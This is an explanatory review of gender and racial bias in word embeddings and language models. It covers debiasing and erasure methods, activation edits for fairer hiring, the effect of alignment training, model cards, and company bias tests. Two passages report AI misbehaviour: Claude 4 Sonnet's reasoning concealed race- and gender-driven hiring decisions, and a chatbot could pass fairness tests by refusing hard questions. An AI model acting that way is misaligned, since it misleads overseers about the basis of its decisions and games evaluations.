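A word can lose its gender coordinate and still reveal its old association through other coordinates. In this invented example, the first coordinate is gender, the second is how often the word appears in texts about looking after people, and the third is whether the job requires a degree:

| | Original vector | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
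| receptionist | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| architect | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |

All four words are now equally close to "she" and "he". But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" has only fallen from 0.87 to 0.80, because both words have a high second coordinate, which is correlated with gender. A program that sorts the words into two groups by similarity will still put "nurse" with "receptionist" and "architect" with "captain". Given that "nurse" was originally closer to "she" and "captain" to "he", the program can classify the other two words correctly.

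Bolukbasi and colleagues called such links indirect bias. They reported that after hard debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest to "softball", although "bookkeeper" still was. They called this promising but said they had no ground truth to measure it against. Their own measure of indirect bias, the share of a similarity that disappears when the gender direction is removed, couldn't show whether debiasing had removed these links. It gives only 8% for "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example, and it is zero for any two words already neutralized.

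Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender association remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words with the strongest male association in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female association, leaving out words like "mother" that have a gender by definition. A program with no gender labels then sorted the words' debiased vectors into two clusters. In a second test, they trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 strongly associated words and used it to predict the original association of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

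They also tested a gender-neutral version of GloVe from 2018 by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. These vectors were newly trained with a method that pushes gender into the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

| | Clusters that match the old association | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, original | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| word2vec, hard-debiased | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| GloVe, ordinary | 100% | 98.7% |
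| GloVe, gender-neutral | 85.6% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They considered this the real danger, since a program that learns from a company's biased hiring records could favour typically male words in a CV without ever using "he" or "she". They acknowledged that the earlier paper had mentioned indirect bias, but criticised it for not measuring its extent before and after debiasing or offering a solution.

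The 92.5% figure probably overstates how much stereotyping remained, because the words with the strongest female association included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", which should stay close to each other in any good set of vectors. The result for occupations is better evidence of remaining stereotypes. In the hard-debiased vectors, an occupation's original gender association still correlated at 0.61 with the number of typically male words among its nearest neighbours, compared with 0.75 before debiasing.

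### Removing every linear trace

If gender is spread over many directions, they can be removed one after another. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to tell typically male words from typically female ones using a weighted sum of each vector's coordinates. They deleted the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. In the example with four occupations, the next round after neutralizing would delete the second coordinate, which would end the grouping by gender but also make "nurse" identical to "architect".

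Removing gender did little damage to real GloVe vectors, and their fit with people's judgements of word similarity improved. A linear classifier's accuracy in recovering the old gender association fell from 100% to 49.3%. Deleting ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he". But a small neural network, which can combine coordinates in more complicated ways, still recovered the association 85.0% of the time. Words' neighbours also remained informative about gender, with a correlation of 0.73 for occupations, down from 0.85.

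Later work showed that so many rounds were unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the other words less. Nora Belrose and colleagues then showed in *LEACE* (2023) that a constant guess does as well as any linear classifier if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, they get the same average score whatever weights the classifier uses, and it minimizes the usual measures of error by giving everyone the same answer.

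Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average of all x)

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes just one direction.

The team tested gender erasure on short online biographies that BERT, an older Google language model, had turned into vectors. A classifier predicted each person's profession, and the team measured bias as the typical gap, within a profession, between how often the classifier was right for women and for men. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the team retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

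A theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) may help explain this. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men, and one coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. An edit that equalizes these averages must either make the coordinate useless for recognising nurses or give women and men different average values within at least one profession, which makes gender detectable there. After erasing attributes with *LEACE*, He, Li and colleagues found such traces in all four image models they tested. Their alternative equalizes the averages separately within each outcome (here, profession). Ravfogel and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2020, and in their test on biographies they trained each classifier on people from a single profession.

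All these guarantees apply only to linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues suspected that no practical edit can hide an attribute from every possible classifier without badly damaging the vectors.

### Editing a language model as it reads

Each layer of a language model also computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The numbers in this vector are called activations and depend on the surrounding text. According to *MidSteer* (2026), erasing a direction from these vectors is a special case of the *LEACE* formula if the vectors are standardized.

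Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a related edit to make hiring decisions fairer. They first ran each model on invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, that differed only in the race or gender of the person described. At every layer, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, u, for race and another for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along u. Whenever the model read a new text, they replaced the activations v of every token with

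new v = v − (v · u − b)u

If texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1, the intervention sets every token's value along that direction to 2. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks set the value to zero instead, but this left some models unable to give valid answers.

They tested the edit on 111 real IT CVs, changing the names to signal race and gender, and prompted four open models to decide whether to interview each candidate. Telling the models not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. With those details, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The edit reduced such gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all cases.

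The edit also worked on clues that were not used to build it. When the CVs had no names but mentioned either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory), the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. This partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's worry that other features would reveal the group. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by a modest 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

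Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning, so reading the model's explanations would not have exposed this bias.

The experiment covered only two races and two genders, the decisions were hypothetical, and most prompts lacked job descriptions. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell chatbots rarely give to customers. Equal interview rates do not prove that the model now evaluates the groups the same way.

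Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such hidden differences in three small open models. They found a direction for expertise by comparing the activations for sentences typical of experts and of beginners. Pushing the activations of one model, Llama-3-8B, away from expertise cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. In a separate test with questions about work, a user's stated race, gender or income shifted the activations along this direction, but the difficulty of the model's answers mostly changed only with income. The paper is inconsistent about whether the shifts for race and gender were statistically significant. Fuentes and Mueller did not test whether Karvonen and Marks's edit would remove them, and nobody else seems to have repeated the edit in hiring yet.

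### Training the bias away

Chatbot developers usually rely on training instead, first on examples of good answers (instruction training) and then on preferences (RLHF). They don't have to find a gender direction or list the neutral words, but they can't be sure what the model will learn from the examples.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) measured the overall effect by comparing ten models before and after this training. The models chose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, and each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Across all 20 trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than equally qualified men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White candidates, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than non-disabled candidates.

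In the ten matched pairs, training made the preferences for women and for Black candidates about five times as strong, and the penalty for disability about 2.5 times as strong. But the untrained models barely responded to these traits or to qualifications, and training also made the models give qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. The penalty for disability therefore shrank relative to qualifications. It was also far smaller than among human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in earlier field experiments. The comparison covers instruction and preference training together, so it can't show which of them caused the changes.

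Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found signs of a change over time. They gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the newer models significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black-sounding or female names, by up to 3.0 points for race and 5.8 for gender, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap in either. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in training, which is plausible but untested. The study includes only one model from 2023, and that model had already been through preference training, so preference training alone can't explain the difference.

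Favouring women over equally qualified men is also unequal treatment, and it can be hard to remove. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese CVs and found that all of them scored women higher, even when instructed to disregard names and gender. Women also scored higher on expected fit with Japanese workplace culture, which men have long dominated. The paper suggests that the models apply a general rule in favour of diversity without considering the setting.

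Models that favour women in hiring can still show older stereotypes when setting pay, so an employer who checks only their hiring decisions could miss the bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less. Some suggested about 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the men, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from the wording, because the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act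 as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a difference that matters. Wang and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why disabled candidates fare worst. Rules against race and sex discrimination mostly require employers to treat people alike, whereas American disability law also requires reasonable accommodation, such as changes to a job or workplace. A model that has learned only to treat everyone alike might mark an applicant down for a gap in employment without accounting for their recovery from an injury. The training data may also contribute. In the safety examples used to train the open model Olmo 3, conversations that argued for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

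Editing vectors can also remove useful information. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept the link between women and ovarian cancer, and Karvonen and Marks said they did not want to erase all of a model's information about race and gender. A model that gives medical advice, for example, needs to use a patient's sex to estimate which diseases are likely.

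## What laboratories reported and what practitioners said

Laboratories know things about their systems that outsiders can only guess at, such as which data went into a model and which flaws the developers have found. They also have products to sell, so their claims about those products need careful reading. By 2017, senior people at the large companies were speaking openly about bias, but they mostly promised to work on it and published figures much less often.

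### Statements and new teams

John Giannandrea, then head of AI at Google, played down the danger of killer robots ahead of a company conference in 2017. He said the real safety question was that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased", according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger*. He wanted developers to be open about their training data and to look for hidden biases in it. He also said he would not trust a medical system if he didn't know how it worked or what data it was trained on.

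MIT Technology Review pointed out that Google was selling machine-learning tools to businesses with little expertise, which could easily use them to build biased systems. Google's admission that such products can be biased is more believable because a seller gains little by making it. But blaming the data also shifts responsibility to whoever supplies it, often the customer. Google did not fully follow the advice itself, since the training data for its object-recognition service was still secret when Facebook researchers tested the service two years later.

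In a Reddit question session in August 2016, Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain team, said he was worried about the lack of diversity among AI researchers and called an AI apocalypse "a completely made-up fear" (The Lowdown Blog, 2016). The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported his reasons in *Why AI Needs Diversity* (2016). Dean said that people with different expertise and perspectives achieve things together that none of them could do alone, and he praised the mix of backgrounds in Google Brain's residency programme. His examples were all academic fields, such as physics and biology. Campolo and colleagues gave figures on gender and race. Women were about 18% of American computer science graduates but 11% of computer engineers, and African Americans and Hispanics made up 27% of the population but 11% of employees in the technology sector.

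Microsoft formed a research group in New York called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Microsoft Research's web page for the group, *FATE* (2017), dates from March of that year. In an early description, Microsoft Research called it "a new group" and advertised a one-year research post. The group still exists, and Microsoft researchers played a large part in two of the studies described below.

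DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, announced an ethics unit in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that "technology is not value neutral" and promised research with outside experts, a set of principles and a group of independent advisers. They praised ProPublica's work on criminal justice software but reported no test of any DeepMind system. The unit had eight staff, and DeepMind hoped to triple its size within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). DeepMind had just been through a dispute over its use of patients' records, so it had a reputation to repair. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the new unit was separate from the ethics board promised when Google bought the company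 in 2014. That board did not meet until 2016, and its members were still secret.

These announcements are good evidence that the companies knew about the problem, but not of how biased any product was or whether it improved. Google Brain's count of countries in image collections and Jigsaw's tests of its comment classifiers are the useful documents from the same period on those questions. Other people could check them, and Jigsaw itself later found a fault in one of its measures.

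### The AI Now recommendations

Campolo and colleagues made ten recommendations in 2017, several of which asked companies for this kind of evidence. Two of the four authors, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, also worked at Google and Microsoft, so some of the criticism came from inside the industry.

The recommendations were that companies should test systems for bias before release, publish the methods and results with clear version numbers, and keep monitoring the systems in different communities after release. They also called for standards to track where training datasets come from and how people use them, and for figures on how many women and minorities work in AI research. Companies were urged to hire experts from outside computer science and give them the power to make decisions. Under the recommendations, ethical codes also needed "strong oversight and accountability mechanisms".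 DeepMind's launch post did not describe any such mechanisms.

In their sixth recommendation, Campolo and colleagues warned against technical approaches that seek a one-time "fix" for fairness. They doubted that anyone could correct the effects of discrimination in education, health care or criminal justice without knowing its history in each field. They also noted that bias can be profitable, since insurers and lenders have long made money by serving only the least risky customers. Companies that profit this way may not want to correct the bias even if they could.

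Later trials of debiased word vectors and group-specific cut-offs mostly support this argument, which was not itself a finding. Technical remedies can still help if someone keeps checking them.

### What product teams said they needed

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 commercial product teams at 10 major companies, asking what they did about unfairness. Their products included chatbots, web search, translation and software that marks essays. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft Research, and the fifth, Kenneth Holstein, began the project as an intern there.

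Most interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and went through each stage of building a product. Interviewees recalled times when they had discovered a fairness problem, then said what they would ask an all-knowing oracle if they faced it again. The researchers hoped this would bring out needs that people might not mention because they assumed no tool could meet them. They then ran an anonymous survey of 267 practitioners to check how common the main themes were.

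The biggest mismatch was over data. Academic researchers mostly took the dataset as given and looked for a better algorithm, as in most of the remedies described earlier. Many product teams could change the dataset, and saw it as the most important place to intervene. In the survey, 65% said their team had some control over data collection. Among the 21% whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, which made it the most common remedy. (That is only about 40 people.)

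Teams had little help deciding what data to collect. One engineer called the process "almost like the wild west". Another, who worked on essay marking, needed high-scoring essays by African American students. These were rare in the data, and finding them meant paying people to mark every essay. A developer of image-captioning software said the team often guessed wrong about how many extra pictures it needed, and each attempt could take two weeks.

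The same developer gave some of the best evidence for Dean's point about diversity. Customers complained that the software recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from others. The developer could have added pictures of a star they recognised, such as Beyoncé, but nobody on the team knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like. Holstein and colleagues thought hiring more diverse teams would help but would not be enough, because no team can know every culture in which a global product is sold.

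Published fairness measures often did not fit practitioners' products. Most of them need each person's race or sex, which companies that serve American schools are usually not allowed to collect. One team that made hiring software wrote a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it. Many measures also concern how jobs or loans are allocated, while the harms caused by search engines and captioning software mainly involve how people are portrayed. A search team that tried to change its image results for "CEO", which were mostly white men, learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" results.

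Some teams found simple solutions that didn't involve changing the algorithm. When image-captioning software kept calling female doctors nurses, its developers replaced both words with "healthcare professional". The captions became less informative but no longer mislabeled female doctors. Other quick fixes, such as blocking certain outputs, sometimes harmed another group of users.

About half of those surveyed said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had found serious issues only after release. Just 21% said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave none.

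The true picture may have been worse than Holstein and colleagues reported. They had looked for teams whose products had already attracted bad publicity, and warned that these people might be unusually motivated. Many others refused to talk because they feared leaks to the press. The study recorded what teams tried and wanted but did not test whether it worked. More data, for instance, would not have helped in the worked example where two groups followed opposite patterns.

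Several interviewees wanted a checklist for fairness like the ones they had for accuracy. Microsoft Research produced one in 2020 with almost 50 engineers from a dozen companies (Kaufman, 2020, *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist*). Teams using it are meant to define their own fairness criteria instead of ticking "yes" or "no".

### Datasheets and model cards

Two proposals from 2018 were meant to make documentation routine. One, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. Much of the work took place at Microsoft.

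A datasheet answers questions in seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: why the creators made it, and who paid.
- Composition: what it contains, whether it represents some larger population, and how many people it includes from each subgroup it identifies.
- Collection: how the data were gathered, what the workers earned, and whether the people in the data knew, agreed and could later withdraw.
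- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling.
- Uses, including those the creators advise against.
- Distribution.
- Maintenance.

One datasheet question is whether a sample is representative in its "geographic coverage", and how the creators checked. An honest answer for ImageNet would have shown developers its American skew years before Google Brain's audit. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the sheet. They hoped creators would read the questions before collecting data and change their plans in response. They also said a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so a buyer still has to trust whoever wrote it.

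In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, proposed a similar one- to two-page document for trained models. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people or types of camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

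The quantitative analyses are the most important part of a model card for bias. They give results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court concluded that the company could not have done this because it hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers. A card that reports sex and race separately could hide bias against Black women in the same way.

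The section on training data is weaker. According to the template, this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and companies need only give minimal details, such as how the data are distributed across groups. A company can therefore publish a complete model card without revealing what Giannandrea said buyers should know. Companies probably would not have adopted the format otherwise.

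### How fully developers fill them in

Model cards became standard on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined its 74,970 models as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards were often thin:

| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
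|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Even completed evaluation sections seldom contain much about bias. Only 26.9% of them, or roughly 4% of all model cards, discussed results, and these tended to be averages over a whole test set. Most lacked the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card around.

A basic model card takes little time to write. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. This gives developers some reason to write cards, but 40 minutes is hardly enough to test a model on different groups, which takes the most work.

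Dataset documentation is often incomplete too. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that developers often omit the section on social impact, biases and other limitations or leave it blank, though those who fill it in tend to write at length. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) suggests that documentation other than model and system cards has spread so little partly because a company that describes its training data may reveal that it used some of the data unlawfully.

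The subject now appears more often, but seldom in depth. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found something about bias and fairness in about 60% of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, often only in general terms. This does not prove an improvement since 2022, because the samples and methods differ. Their proposed scoring system also reflects changed priorities, with 3 points out of 100 for tests of fairness and bias, and 5 each for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

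Different developers also report results in ways that are hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found systematic gaps in the reporting of 101,843 test results for 5,816 models. *Position* (2026), which argues that fairness failures in generative models are a problem of evaluation, proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require developers to report results for each group, how much a model's answers change between runs, and how often it refuses to answer. Refusals matter because a chatbot could look fair in a test simply by declining the difficult questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports an older proposal, recommending that no organisation admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet.

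### Companies' tests of their own chatbots

OpenAI's 2019 model card for GPT-2 warned that the model reflects biases in its training and advised against using it with the public unless those deploying it first studied the biases relevant to the intended use. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 included measurements of bias. The model was more likely to follow 83% of the 388 occupations tested with a word for a man than with one for a woman, and it used words such as "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions. The GPT-4 report of 2023 relied more on examples of biased answers than on figures.

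Later reports often used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. A single score from such a test can mislead. In 2024 OpenAI reported that o1-preview chose the right answer 94% of the time when the question contained enough information, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. But o1-preview was less likely to answer "unknown" when the question didn't contain enough information, which is where stereotypes do the most harm.

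In October 2024 OpenAI published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study closer to ordinary use. The team included Alex Beutel, who had worked on adversarial training at Google, and Adam Kalai, who had worked on word vectors at Microsoft. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the team compared its answers to the same request from users with different names. In one example, an older model took "ECE" to mean early childhood education when the user was Jessica, and electrical and computer engineering when the user was William. By using a second language model to check the answers for stereotypes, the team could study real conversations without people reading them.

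OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of answers between names, and said that fewer than 1% of the differences it did find reflected a harmful stereotype. Harmful stereotypes were most common in stories, and less common in newer models than in older ones. The study is more informative than a test using invented questions because it covers what people actually ask. But outsiders cannot repeat it on the private conversations, and the grading model's ratings matched those of human raters less often for race than for gender. The study measured bias towards the person typing, so it provides little evidence about bias when recruiters use ChatGPT to compare applicants.

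In 2025 the companies turned to political bias. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checked whether the answers gave the model's own opinions, covered only one side, dismissed or inflamed the user's view, or refused without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models, and strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed political bias, a figure that is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

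A month later, Anthropic published a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A model counts as even-handed if it helps equally well with both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's own model did the main grading, which could bias the scores in Anthropic's favour, but two competitors scored higher, and Anthropic released the test so that others could run it.

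Testing whether a model helps both sides equally is similar to testing for demographic parity, and has the same weakness. The test doesn't require deciding who is right, so it would also reward a model for defending a false claim as skillfully as a true one. It does not measure how a model treats women, Black people or speakers of a dialect.

### Which bias the rules are about

In July 2025, shortly before these tests appeared, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, and cites an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Guidance issued that December told agencies to ask sellers for documents such as model cards. OpenAI and Anthropic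 both wanted government customers, which gave them a commercial reason to publish evidence of neutrality, though the timing does not prove that this was their motive.

Another order, from April 2025, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Private lawsuits and enforcement of state laws are still possible, but a company concerned only with federal enforcement now has less reason to compare selection rates between groups, as the four-fifths rule does.

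The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases, including those that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Under strict conditions, it lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct these biases, which addresses one of the obstacles that Holstein and colleagues heard about.

The two approaches could place conflicting demands on a developer. Suppose a chatbot makes nearly every engineer in its stories a man, and its maker trains it to include more women. A European regulator might see a sensible correction, while an American agency might ask whether the company had built in an ideological preference. However, the American order allows such choices if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so disclosure may satisfy both. The AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to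 document how they detect "identifiable biases" in their data, where applicable. They must give regulators this documentation on request but do not have to publish it.
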